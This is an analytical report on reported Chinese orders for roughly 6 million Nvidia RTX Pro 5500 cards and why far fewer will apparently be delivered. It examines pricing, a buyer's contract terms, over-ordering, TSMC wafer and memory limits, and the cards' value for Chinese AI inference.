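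The card was also still being brought to market when the orders came in. Nvidia's website listed it as coming soon on October 9, according to 第一财经's *豪购2万张英伟达GPU，300872，股价大涨* (2026). People in the industry said the same day that its price was not final, according to 财联社's *A股公司购买2万张英伟达GPU，最新回应* (2026). Reuters published the order total just 11 days later.

It is also unclear who placed the orders with Nvidia. The company sells many of its products through distributors and server makers, and Reuters reported that Nvidia had warned "customers and partners". Some of the requests for the 6 million cards may therefore have come from intermediaries acting for the companies that will use them.

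### How the sum is made up

The $70 billion is a sticker value, the number of cards times a quoted price:

6,000,000 × $11,400 = $68.4 billion

Reuters's sources said orders had passed 6 million cards, and another 140,000 would bring the total to $70 billion. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent account for a little over $35 billion of that, and other Chinese customers for the rest.

There is no evidence that Chinese firms have paid anything close to the first $35 billion, although Tom's Hardware wrote that they had reportedly "spent" it. Tansun, the one buyer whose terms are public, pays for most of its cards only when they are ready to ship.

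Two of Reuters's sources gave the price of $11,400, which applies to the three large companies. Smaller buyers may pay more. 第一财经 found an online presale listing at 89,999 yuan and estimated a price of 80,000 to 120,000 yuan based on similar cards. Chinese sellers were asking 61,000 to 77,000 yuan for the RTX Pro 5000 with 72 GB of memory, and 123,000 to 146,000 yuan for the RTX Pro 6000 with 96 GB.

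These prices are closer to Reuters's figure than they look. At about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, $11,400 is roughly 76,000 yuan. Chinese retail prices normally include a 13% value-added tax, and without it the presale price would be about 79,600 yuan, or $11,900. The price is therefore probably about right, and most of the uncertainty in the $70 billion comes from the number of cards.

### The Tansun contract

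Tansun Technology (天阳科技) supplies software and consulting mainly to banks and has recently begun renting out computing power. On the morning of October 9, it announced on WeChat that it had agreed to buy 20,000 of the cards. It gave no further details, but its shares closed up 12.38% that day, according to Yicai Global's *Tansun Surges on News of Deal to Purchase 20,000 Nvidia GPUs* (2026).

Tansun published a formal filing on October 13, after regulators pressed it to. The Shenzhen stock exchange also sent it a supervisory letter, which 东方财富网's *天阳科技蹭“英伟达”热点 收到交易所监管函* (2026) describes. The exchange called the WeChat announcement inaccurate and incomplete because Tansun had not explained what the cards were for or how uncertain the deal was. Nothing in the article suggests that the contract is fictitious.

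The filing, 天阳科技's *关于签订日常经营合同的公告* (2026), sets out the main terms. Tansun makes an advance payment, then pays for each batch after inspecting it and before the seller ships it. The advance counts toward the last batch. If Tansun pays more than 30 days late, the seller can cancel the contract and keep the advance. Tansun also owes penalties and compensation if it returns cards partway through the contract or fails to collect them.

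Tansun is committed to buying the cards, but nobody has firmly committed to delivering them. The seller owes no penalty for a delay if it can show that the manufacturer caused it. If the manufacturer's problems prevent the seller from supplying the cards at all, it refunds Tansun's money and has no further liability.

证券时报's *天阳科技拟采购2万张英伟达GPU产品 用于AI应用推理等* reports that Tansun calls the seller "Company X" and has withheld its name as a trade secret. The seller is probably a distributor or server maker. It is almost certainly not Nvidia, because the contract refers separately to the original manufacturer. Whether the seller has a matching order with Nvidia is not public.

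Paying for the cards would also strain Tansun's finances. 第一财经 estimates the price at 1.6 to 2.4 billion yuan. Tansun had 508 million yuan in cash at the end of June, and in 2025 it lost 138 million yuan on revenue of 1.78 billion. Slow delivery has some advantages for a company with so little cash, which plans to combine its own money with bank credit and lease financing and to reuse funds as the batches arrive.

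The contract shows that at least some of the demand is backed by legal and financial commitments. But 20,000 cards are only 0.3% of the reported total, and ByteDance, which buys far more chips than Tansun, could probably negotiate easier terms.

### Why the total may overstate demand

Customers who expect a supplier to ration its product have a reason to order more than they need. A buyer that needs 100 cards and expects to receive 10% of its order will order 1,000. Supply-chain researchers call this the rationing game.

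Suppose ten buyers each need 100 cards, and the supplier has 500 to divide in proportion to orders. If every buyer orders 100, each gets 50. If every buyer orders 1,000, each still gets 50, but total orders rise from 1,000 to 10,000 and the share of orders delivered falls from 50% to 5%. Each buyer still has a reason to exaggerate, because one that ordered only 100 while the other nine ordered 1,000 would get about five cards.

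Over-ordering works only if Nvidia considers order size when it divides its supply, and Nvidia's method is not public. It is also risky if the buyer cannot withdraw. Under terms like Tansun's, a company that ordered ten times what it needed could face a ruinous bill if all the cards arrived. That risk is small when everyone expects a severe shortage.

There is little sign that Nvidia's warning of 5% to 10% led buyers to inflate their orders. Orders totaled more than 6 million on October 20 and about 6 million on November 4. But buyers may have inflated their orders before the warning, since they could guess from the card's launch that supply would be limited.

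The industry ministry's questions about buying plans may also have encouraged buyers to give high numbers, because a company that thought the ministry might set a quota would not want to give a low one.

The total may also count the same demand more than once. A company that wants 1,000 cards can ask three server makers for 1,000 each and buy from whichever delivers first. Nvidia would then see requests for 3,000.

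Orders from rental companies such as Tansun may also overlap with their customers' orders. 第一财经 reports that Tansun offers long-term computing services to leading internet companies and AI developers. Under its contract, Tansun would hand over a copy of the end user's contract, with that user's consent, if the manufacturer faces an audit. The clause may be standard, but it is consistent with a plan to use the cards for somebody else. If that customer had also ordered cards directly for the same work, both orders could be in the 6 million.

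### Why much of the demand is probably real

Prices are better evidence than orders because buyers have to pay them. The RTX Pro 6000D sold for about 50,000 yuan in 2025, so the later doubling that 权 reports would bring it to about 100,000 yuan. That is well above the roughly 76,000 yuan that the largest companies would pay for an RTX Pro 5500, which has the same memory size and bandwidth.

Buyers were also paying high black-market prices for more powerful Nvidia hardware that the US bars from China. In *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips*, Mujtaba (2026) reported in June that the price of Blackwell systems had reached $1.1 million, about double the original.

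Neither price shows that China could use 6 million cards. The RTX Pro 6000D became scarcer when production ended, and in a small market a few desperate buyers can set the price. A 24,000-yuan gap between the old card's resale price and the new card's bulk price would also encourage dealers to order cards just to resell them.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* covered a report that export-compliant chips were filling part of China's computing shortage. A million chips a year is a large market for restricted products, but the RTX Pro 5500 orders are six times as large. Some buyers may have requested several years' supply at once.

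The orders therefore probably overstate what the companies could install in 2027, perhaps by a factor of two or more. But over-ordering is unlikely to explain the whole shortage. One large buyer projects that China will receive 700,000 cards by the end of 2027, which would meet real demand only if the orders were more than eight times that demand.

### The RTX Pro 6000D in 2025

Forecasts for a very similar card had proved far too optimistic a year earlier. In the summer of 2025, JPMorgan expected Nvidia to produce about 1.5 million RTX Pro 6000D cards in the second half of the year, and Morgan Stanley predicted 2 million. By mid-September, some of China's major technology companies had decided not to order any, according to a Reuters story published by CP24, *Nvidia’s new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms*.

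The companies had better options, or thought they soon would. In their tests the RTX Pro 6000D was slower than the GeForce RTX 5090, which unofficial sellers in China offered at less than half the price despite the US ban. The H20, which Nvidia was allowed to sell again, cost $10,000 to $12,000 but had almost three times the 6000D's memory bandwidth. Buyers also hoped the US government would approve the B30A, a planned Blackwell chip that was supposed to offer up to six times the H20's performance for twice its price.

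The week Nvidia began shipping the card, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told companies to stop testing it and cancel their orders. Several of them had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands of the cards, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Even without the instruction, orders of that size from a handful of companies would have fallen far short of the banks' forecasts.

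Nvidia reportedly cut its production plans as well. TweakTown's *NVIDIA reportedly cuts B40 AI GPU production* (2025) relayed a market note that put 2025 production of the China card, there called the B40, at 900,000 units instead of 1.5 to 2 million. According to the note, Chinese companies were relying mainly on RTX 5090s, older Nvidia data-center chips and some domestic products. TweakTown's source was a social media post, so the production figure is less reliable than the Reuters and Bloomberg accounts of weak demand and cancelled orders.

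The 2026 total is better evidence of demand than the bank forecasts, because it comes from what customers asked for, while the forecasts were mostly estimates of what Nvidia would produce. But the earlier episode shows how quickly Chinese orders for Nvidia chips can disappear.

By the autumn of 2026 the alternatives had worsened. Beijing was holding up imports of the more powerful H200, and ByteDance and Tencent had to keep their first shipments in Hong Kong, according to *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). Black-market systems had become very expensive. Companies that had turned down the RTX Pro 6000D at about $7,000 were now asking for millions of RTX Pro 5500 cards at $11,400, over 60% more per card. Some of that demand may be exaggerated, but their willingness to discuss this price is a large change.

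China's industry ministry sent this year's favorable signals, but the 2025 instruction to cancel came from the internet regulator, which could step in again even if the ministry approves. A second such instruction could be costly for a buyer like Tansun. The contract terms Tansun disclosed protect the seller if the manufacturer cannot deliver, but they do not similarly protect a buyer whose government forbids the purchase. Chinese contract law might still excuse the buyer.

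## Why Nvidia cannot supply more

Tom's Hardware blamed the shortfall on "supply constraints". This could mean that Nvidia cannot get enough chips or memory, that it would rather use them in more profitable products, or that the card has only just gone into production. The slow start of production explains most of the 1% figure, which covers deliveries only until early March 2027. It explains very little of the longer shortage. One large buyer expects about 12% of the Chinese orders to arrive by the end of 2027, and the most likely causes are scarce graphics memory and Nvidia's own priorities. A lack of factory capacity for the chip is a weaker explanation, although press reports mention it most.

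| Explanation | Reported | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Slow start | Samples in December 2026, commercial deliveries from early 2027 | How many cards the launch period costs |
| Too few chips | Two people expect Nvidia to use much of its TSMC capacity for Rubin, its next data-center platform | The number of wafers the orders need, and TSMC's output on the card's process |
| Too little memory | Warnings in 2025 about memory for similar Nvidia cards | That memory also limits this card |
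| Nvidia's priorities | Nvidia favors its more profitable processors | Sales per wafer, and the effect of political risk |

### A new card with an old chip

A chip as complex as the GB202 takes roughly three to four months to fabricate. Packaging, board assembly and testing take several more weeks. If Nvidia had ordered extra chips on October 20, the day Reuters published the order total, few of the resulting cards would have reached China by early March, too late to change the first deliveries much.

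The RTX Pro 5500 workstation card uses the GB202 chip, which Nvidia has also used in the RTX 5090 gaming card since early 2025. The GB202 has 192 processing blocks, and Nvidia switches some of them off in each product. TechRadar notes that the RTX 5090 and the RTX Pro 5500 both use 170 blocks, unlike any other GB202 card in its comparison. Chips that Nvidia has sorted for the RTX 5090 should therefore suit the RTX Pro 5500 too. But the new card needs its own circuit board, with memory on both sides, and server makers have to test it in their machines.

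The launch period matters much less by the end of 2027. At the 64,000 cards a month that the buyers' forecasts imply, three lost months would mean about 190,000 fewer cards, a small part of the expected shortfall of 5.3 million.

### How many wafers the orders need

TSMC makes chips on round silicon wafers 300 mm across and then cuts each wafer into rectangular dies. A wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, and a GB202 die takes up about 750:

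70,700 ÷ 750 ≈ 94

About 24 of those dies would hang over the edge of the wafer, which leaves 70. If 70% of them work well enough for this card, a wafer provides 49:

6,000,000 ÷ 49 ≈ 122,000 wafers

The 70% yield is an assumption, since neither company publishes the real figure. It may be too low, because a die with a few faulty blocks can still have 170 good ones. At 90% the orders would need about 95,000 wafers, and at 50% about 171,000.

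TSMC makes the GB202 on a 4-nanometer process, a refinement of its 5 nm process. These names label generations of technology and no longer refer to a physical dimension of the chip. TSMC reports revenue from both processes under 5 nm. It does not publish the number of wafers, but estimates for 3 nm, the next generation, can serve as a comparison. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) put 3 nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. According to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), 5 nm brought in 33% of wafer revenue that quarter and 3 nm brought in 30%.

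TSMC's revenue from 5 nm wafers was thus about 10% higher than its revenue from 3 nm wafers. Since 5 nm wafers are cheaper, it must have sold more than 10% more of them. But 3 nm capacity was growing quickly, and 3 nm shipments that quarter were probably below the capacity that TechNode gives. A fair guess for 5 nm is 150,000 to 200,000 wafers a month, or about 1.8 to 2.4 million a year.

| Cards | What the number represents | Wafers | Share of a year's 5 nm output | 3 GB memory chips |
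|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1% of the orders, by early March 2027 | 1,200 | Under 0.1% | 1.7 million |
| 700,000 | One buyer's projection to the end of 2027 | 14,300 | 0.6% to 0.8% | 20 million |
| 3 million | Reported worldwide maximum for 2027 | 61,000 | 3% | 84 million |
| 6 million | All the Chinese orders | 122,000 | 5% to 7% | 168 million |

Making the cards that China expects by early March takes about five hours of TSMC's 5 nm output. Even if the capacity estimate is badly wrong, a lack of machines cannot explain why China expects so few.

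Making all 6 million cards would be harder because it would take about 10,000 wafers a month for a year, and TSMC has no large idle factory. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said the company historically adds no capacity to a process once it has reached its target, though he was announcing an exception for 3 nm. Nvidia would therefore have to outbid other 5 nm customers or make fewer of its own 5 nm products.

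### Whether Rubin is taking the capacity

Two of Reuters's unnamed sources expect Rubin to use much of Nvidia's TSMC capacity from 2027. Stan reports that TSMC declined to comment on this. Radar Digital states as fact that TSMC's capacity is going to newer products, including Rubin.

But TSMC makes Rubin's processors on 3 nm lines and the GB202 on 5 nm lines, so more Rubin chips do not automatically mean fewer GB202 chips.

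The two could still compete because TSMC is converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm. Wei said in April that the company was converting 5 nm tools in Tainan, Taiwan, and AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026) lists the same measure in its summary of the October call. 정 (2026), in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*, expects 3 nm output to rise from 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 180,000 at the end of 2026. TSMC's first additional 3 nm factory does not start volume production until 2027, so much of this year's increase must have come from existing sites.

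Revenue figures suggest that 5 nm has not lost much so far. Its share of wafer revenue fell from 36% in the first quarter of 2026 to 28% in the third, a figure that 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, also gives. But TSMC's total revenue grew from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion over the same period. Multiplying each share by total revenue gives a rough trend:

| Quarter of 2026 | 5 nm | 3 nm |
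|---|---|---|
| First | $12.9 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Second | $13.3 billion | $12.1 billion |
| Third | $13.1 billion | $15.4 billion |

Revenue from 5 nm was flat while revenue from 3 nm rose by about 70%. If all the extra 3 nm wafers had displaced 5 nm wafers, 5 nm output would have fallen by at least a quarter. Higher prices could have offset a small decline in output, but probably not one that large.

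Another possibility is that TSMC gives Nvidia a total capacity allowance and lets it choose how to use it, so each extra Rubin wafer might mean one fewer 5 nm wafer. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who say that Nvidia and Apple dominate TSMC's advanced capacity. Wei has also said that TSMC shares capacity flexibly among its 7, 5 and 3 nm processes. There is no public evidence of such an allowance, and Wei said in April that TSMC does not "play favorites" among customers while capacity is tight.

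Nvidia's move to Rubin could free manufacturing capacity for the RTX Pro 5500. Its current data-center chips, such as the B300, are made on the same 5 nm family of processes as the card's GB202 chip. As customers move to Rubin, Nvidia will need fewer 5 nm wafers for data centers. A B300 contains two dies, each slightly larger than a GB202, so every B300 that Nvidia stops making frees enough silicon for about two RTX Pro 5500 cards. This helps only if customers stop wanting the B300 and TSMC does not convert the freed production lines.

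The Rubin explanation is therefore probably too imprecise. Rubin is clearly Nvidia's priority, and TSMC is moving equipment toward the process Rubin uses. But 700,000 cards need less than 1% of a year's 5 nm output, and Nvidia could almost certainly get more than that share if it had everything else the card requires.

The card also avoids advanced packaging, the worst bottleneck in data-center chips. To build a B300, TSMC mounts two processor dies and several stacks of HBM memory on a shared base, a method it calls CoWoS. Wei told analysts in July that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". The RTX Pro 5500 has one die in an ordinary package, with its memory soldered to the circuit board. If packaging is what limits the B300, Nvidia can make more GB202 chips without giving up any data-center sales.

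### Memory

Each card needs 28 memory chips of 3 GB. For the whole Chinese order, that comes to:

6,000,000 × 84 GB = 504 million GB

GDDR7 and HBM are both types of DRAM, the working memory of computers. The world's factories make tens of billions of gigabytes of DRAM a year, so the orders would need only 1% or 2% of the total. But few products other than graphics cards use GDDR7, and makers do not publish how much of it they produce. The Chinese orders would use as much memory as 42 million typical gaming cards with about 12 GB each, which is close to the number of desktop graphics cards the industry sells in a year.

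Memory is a much more serious obstacle than silicon. Nvidia would need 5% to 7% of TSMC's 5 nm output to fill the orders, but it might need about twice the usual supply of GDDR7. Memory companies could make more GDDR7 by shifting production from other kinds of DRAM, but that takes months and would mean giving up sales of HBM and server memory, which AI companies are buying at very high prices.

Memory shortages drove up prices in 2026. Wei told analysts in July that he was "really jealous" of a memory company's 86% gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs). TSMC's own margin was 67.7%, which is exceptional for a manufacturer. He also warned that rising component prices were hurting demand for consumer products.

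GDDR7 supply had looked like a weak point even before then. In 2025 DRAMeXchange, a service that tracks the memory market, reported that Samsung was Nvidia's only GDDR7 supplier and that tight supply could limit production of the RTX Pro 6000 series. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new China-specific RTX 6000D rumored, expected to ship 2 million units* relayed a similar warning about the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia was aiming for at least 1 million of those cards, and up to 2 million if it could overcome the obstacles. If each card used the same amount of memory, the 2026 Chinese orders would need three to six times as much GDDR7 as that plan.

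Nvidia may have found more suppliers since then. Neither Radar Digital nor 권 mentions memory as a cause of the shortage. The people who spoke to Reuters and Bloomberg may know only what Nvidia told them, and Nvidia does not have to explain which part it lacks. Memory supply is fairly likely to prevent Nvidia from making 6 million cards in 2027. It is much less certain to prevent Nvidia from sending China more than 700,000, since 700,000 cards need only about 20 million memory chips.

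### What Nvidia earns from a wafer

Nvidia can use a 5 nm wafer for gaming cards, workstation cards or data-center chips. The table compares sales per wafer, assuming 70% of the dies are usable in every case. Nvidia does not publish a price for the B300, so the $40,000 is only a plausible round number.

| Product | Price | Units per wafer | Sales per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 5090 | $1,999 at launch | 49 | $98,000 |
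| RTX Pro 5500, large Chinese orders | $11,400 | 49 | $559,000 |
| RTX Pro 5500, US listing | $17,999 | 49 | $882,000 |
| B300 | $40,000, assumed | 22 | $880,000 |

The workstation card brings in much more revenue than the gaming card, even at the Chinese price. This is also true per gigabyte of GDDR7, which matters if memory is the scarcer part. The RTX 5090 brings in about $62 per gigabyte, and an RTX Pro 5500 sold to China brings in about $136. The gap in what Nvidia itself receives is probably larger, because board makers and shops take part of the gaming card's retail price.

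Nvidia appears to be acting on this. TechRadar reports that on October 10 a leaker claimed that all future GB202 supply would go to the professional cards. Jeff Fisher, a senior vice president at Nvidia, said six days later that the company had "definitely not" discontinued the RTX 5090, but acknowledged that supply was limited. The German hardware reviewer der8auer then reported that one of Nvidia's board partners could no longer order the kit it needs to build an RTX 5090, which contains a GB202 and 32 GB of memory. The leaks are weak evidence individually, but together they make a shift from gaming to professional cards quite likely.

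If so, Nvidia is taking parts from another product to make its workstation cards, which suggests that GB202 chips, GDDR7 or both are in short supply. The chips may also be going to the RTX Pro 6000, but fewer dies are good enough for that card because it needs 188 working blocks.

The comparison with the B300 is closer. At the assumed price, a wafer of B300 chips brings in 57% more than a wafer of cards for China. That figure compares sales, not profits, and the B300 costs more to finish because of its 288 GB of HBM and its advanced packaging. However, Nvidia earns more from each wafer by selling many data-center chips inside complete systems, along with its own networking equipment. Radar Digital's statement that Nvidia prioritizes its most profitable processors is therefore plausible, but Nvidia gains from making more B300 wafers only if TSMC can package the chips.

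Nvidia may also put customers outside China first. A US reseller lists the card to public agencies at 58% above the price for the large Chinese buyers. American companies that buy in bulk probably pay less than the listed price, and the stronger RTX Pro 6000 limits how many cards Nvidia could sell at that price. But US sales don't need Beijing's approval, and it makes sense for Nvidia to meet US demand before China's.

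None of this suggests that Nvidia is holding back cards to push up the price. A company doing that would normally charge Chinese buyers more, but the reported price of $11,400 is well below both the US listing and the resale price of the old RTX Pro 6000D in China.

The revenue at stake also suggests that Nvidia is not limiting supply purely by choice. The 5.3 million cards that buyers do not expect to receive by the end of 2027 would bring in about $60 billion, while the silicon for them would cost a little over $2 billion, assuming $20,000 per wafer. Nvidia would have a strong reason to find those wafers if it could get the memory and trusted the orders.

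### The risk of building for China

Nvidia has to commit to buying chips and memory months before it can deliver a card. During that time, Washington could require a license or Beijing could tell companies to cancel their orders. Nvidia has already written off stock it built for China.

Nvidia came close to a similar problem with the RTX Pro 6000D. TrendForce's *NVIDIA RTX6000D Reportedly Fails to Gain Traction in China, Stock Surplus Looms* (2025) reported that weak demand might leave the company with many unsold cards. But Nvidia also sells the RTX Pro 5500 outside China, so it could redirect some unsold cards there and put spare GB202 chips into gaming cards. It could therefore build a few hundred thousand cards fairly safely, but not several million, because workstation buyers in the rest of the world could not absorb that many.

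Political risk alone does not justify making so few. Suppose a card costs Nvidia $3,000 to build and becomes worthless if a government blocks the sale. Nvidia gains $8,400 if the sale goes through and loses $3,000 if it does not. It comes out ahead on average as long as the chance of a sale is above 26%:

3,000 ÷ 11,400 ≈ 26%

The chance of a sale is probably well above that, given the favorable signals from China's industry ministry. But when parts are scarce, Nvidia has to compare a risky sale with a safe one. It would still do better using a wafer for the China cards than for RTX 5090s, unless the chance of selling the cards drops below about 18%. However, it would do better using the wafer for B300 chips even if the China sale carried no political risk, provided TSMC can package them.

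Nvidia also has to decide how many of the orders are real. In July, Wei described the same problem at TSMC. He said he believed what each customer told him about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive is ambitious and their combined forecasts are too high. TSMC checks the progress of its customers' customers' data centers to make sure its chips will not end up in storage. If Nvidia asked for another 100,000 wafers to fill Chinese orders, TSMC would have good reason to be skeptical.

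A large deposit would reduce these risks, since the buyer would lose money if it cancelled. Nvidia could ask ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for deposits, which they could easily afford. If they paid and their deliveries then rose well above current forecasts, that would be good evidence that caution had been limiting production. If deliveries stayed the same, a shortage of memory or chips would be the more likely explanation.

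## What the shortfall means for Chinese AI computing

The RTX Pro 5500 would help Chinese companies run AI models much more than it would help them train new ones. The 700,000 cards that one buyer projects by the end of 2027 would add about a tenth to the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025, while all 6 million ordered would have nearly doubled it.

### Running a large model

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB at 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter. It fits in an eight-card server's 672 GB of memory, leaving 172 GB for users' conversations. A model loses some accuracy when compressed to 4 bits, though developers can train it to tolerate the compression.

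Models of this size are now common in China. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) describes a deepening push to build them. The next ones may be too big for one server. The Beijing company Z.AI has planned GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). At 4 bits per parameter, it would need at least 18 cards, which would take three servers.

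Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts, which leaves the cards much less to read. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters, which take up 16 GB at 4 bits, so a bandwidth of 1,398 GB per second limits it to:

1,398 ÷ 16 ≈ 87 tokens a second

This is the highest speed one user could get if the cards took turns, each reading its own layers of the model and passing the result on. It is much faster than anyone reads. But if a model generated 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, the user would wait almost two minutes, compared with about half a minute at the H200's bandwidth.

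The eight cards could instead split every layer and read their parts at the same time, which would raise the theoretical limit to about 700 tokens a second. But the cards would have to exchange results about twice per layer, or 122 times per token in Kimi K2. If each exchange took 30 microseconds over PCIe, which is plausible, the limit would fall to about 200 tokens a second.

### Serving many users at once

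A card that served one conversation at a time would leave nearly all its arithmetic speed unused. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 32-billion-parameter model generating 87 tokens a second needs under 6 trillion operations a second. A card just below the US speed limit could do almost 600 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers.

Operators therefore serve many conversations each time the card reads the parameters. The card must also read a stored record of each conversation, which grows as the text gets longer.

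The table gives upper limits for a simpler case, in which the model fits on one card and uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token. The limits allow 1 GB for each conversation's record, enough for a few thousand words.

| Conversations | Data read for each round of tokens | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 GB | 82 | 82 |
| 10 | 26 GB | 54 | 538 |
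| 30 | 46 GB | 30 | 912 |
| 68 | 84 GB | 17 | 1,132 |

With 68 conversations at once, each user gets about a fifth of the speed of a single conversation, but the card produces 14 times as many tokens in total. Its memory is then full, but it is using only about 12% of its arithmetic speed, so the cuts to that speed that Nvidia probably made to comply with the US limits do little harm when the model is generating text. They do more harm when the model reads a long document, because it processes many input tokens together and arithmetic becomes the limit.

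A mixture-of-experts model gains less from shared reading because different conversations need different parameters. With 300 conversations at once, an eight-card server would need to read nearly all 500 GB of a trillion-parameter model for each round. With delays between the cards, the whole server would probably produce about 4,000 tokens a second.

At that rate, 700,000 cards working half the time would generate about 5.5 quadrillion tokens a year. The China Telecom Research Institute expects China to consume 100 quadrillion in 2026 (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). The projected deliveries could supply about 5% of that, and the full order about half. Both shares are probably higher, because many of the tokens that companies count are input tokens, which take less computation than output tokens. But the institute also expects consumption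 to grow 350-fold by 2030, when even the full order would supply only a small share.

### Why the card is a poor choice for training

Suppose a company trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 4 million tokens per step. If each card does 120 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, 40% of what the export limit allows, the arithmetic for each step takes about 14 seconds on 1,000 cards and 1.4 seconds on 10,000.

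Every card in an eight-card server has to send about 245 GB to combine the adjustments from each step. This takes at least 3.8 seconds over PCIe and about half a second over the H200's links. Adding servers doesn't shorten the exchange. With 10,000 cards, it would take longer than the arithmetic, even before counting traffic between servers. Engineers can run some of the exchange and the arithmetic at the same time, but much of the hardware would still sit idle.

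Large training runs are therefore impractical on the card, though not impossible, and a company with better chips would use those instead. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the links limited 10,000 cards to a tenth of their permitted speed, the same run would take nearly four months, compared with one month at 40% of that speed.

The cards could still help with training indirectly. If ByteDance moved its chatbots onto them, it could use more of its data-center chips to train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from the good ones, also involves a lot of inference, which the cards could do.

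### Compared with China's existing chips

Researchers often count AI chips in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia data-center chip that most leading developers used in 2023 and 2024. The *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, puts the H100's speed at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. An RTX Pro 5500 at the export limit of 600 trillion would count as 0.30 of an H100. It would count as 0.42 by memory bandwidth, since the H100 reads 3,350 GB per second.

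Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. That implies China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total.

| Cards | H100-equivalents by speed | H100-equivalents by bandwidth | Speed as a share of China's end-2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 18,000 | 25,000 | 0.9% |
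| 700,000 | 210,000 | 290,000 | 11% |
| 6 million | 1.8 million | 2.5 million | 91% |

The card's AI speed is unconfirmed, so the figures based on speed are upper limits. China's total AI computing power is even less certain. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates it from how much AI the country uses. Its central assumption is that 20% of China's AI chips are running at any moment, and a change of one percentage point moves the result by about 186,000 H100-equivalents. This implies a total of around 3.7 million H100-equivalents. On that estimate, 700,000 cards would add 6% and the full order about 50%.

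Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said in September that China had 21% of the world's computing capacity, against 46% for the US. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January. China's share would be about 3.2 million if 21% applied to AI chips. But Wu's figure may include ordinary servers, so it is weak support for the higher estimate.

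Speed is also an imperfect measure of inference capacity, which depends on memory bandwidth too. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than 8-bit computing speed, which grew 2.6×. China's stock is probably stronger in bandwidth than its H100-equivalents suggest, because it includes many H20s, which have only 15% of an H100's speed but 1.2 times its bandwidth. The new cards would therefore increase China's total bandwidth by a smaller percentage than its total speed.

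The first 60,000 cards are almost negligible compared with any of these totals. The loss that matters is the gap between 700,000 cards and the number the companies could have used by the end of 2027. If the orders are double the real need, that gap is 2.3 million cards, or about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

### Chinese chips

Huawei's Ascend 950PR is the closest Chinese alternative and reportedly sells at a similar price. The table uses specifications from Huawei's 2025 roadmap, so chips now on sale may differ.

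| | RTX Pro 5500 | Ascend 950PR |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | Under 600 trillion, if compliant | 1,000 trillion |
| Memory | 84 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,398 GB/s | 1,600 GB/s |
| Links to other chips | About 128 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |

The Huawei chip has better specifications in every respect, and its fast links make it far more suitable for training. Chinese companies still ordered millions of Nvidia cards, probably for two reasons. Their engineers have built much of their software on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving it to Huawei's takes time. Huawei also cannot make enough chips.

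Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. A rough calculation turns that into a number. If the world's 15 million H100-equivalents grew 2.6-fold in a year, chipmakers would add 24 million. If Nvidia made 60% of those, Huawei's share would be:

24 million × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 580,000

That equals about 1.9 million RTX Pro 5500s, more than twice what China expects to receive by the end of 2027. But at that rate, Huawei would need almost three years to replace the 5.3 million cards that buyers do not expect to get. The estimate could easily be off by a third in either direction.

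Huawei should improve substantially by 2030, but Somala and Bye think it is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia because export controls restrict its most important means of growth. 권 also points to China's limited access to advanced chipmaking equipment. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is another likely obstacle.

Huawei's AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that the site has up to 286 megawatts of power for computing equipment and about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. The 700,000 Nvidia cards would draw 420 megawatts at full power, more than the whole Horinger site can supply.

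Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, planned to deliver about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its two most advanced models. The plan depends on the same scarce Chinese manufacturing capacity that Huawei uses.

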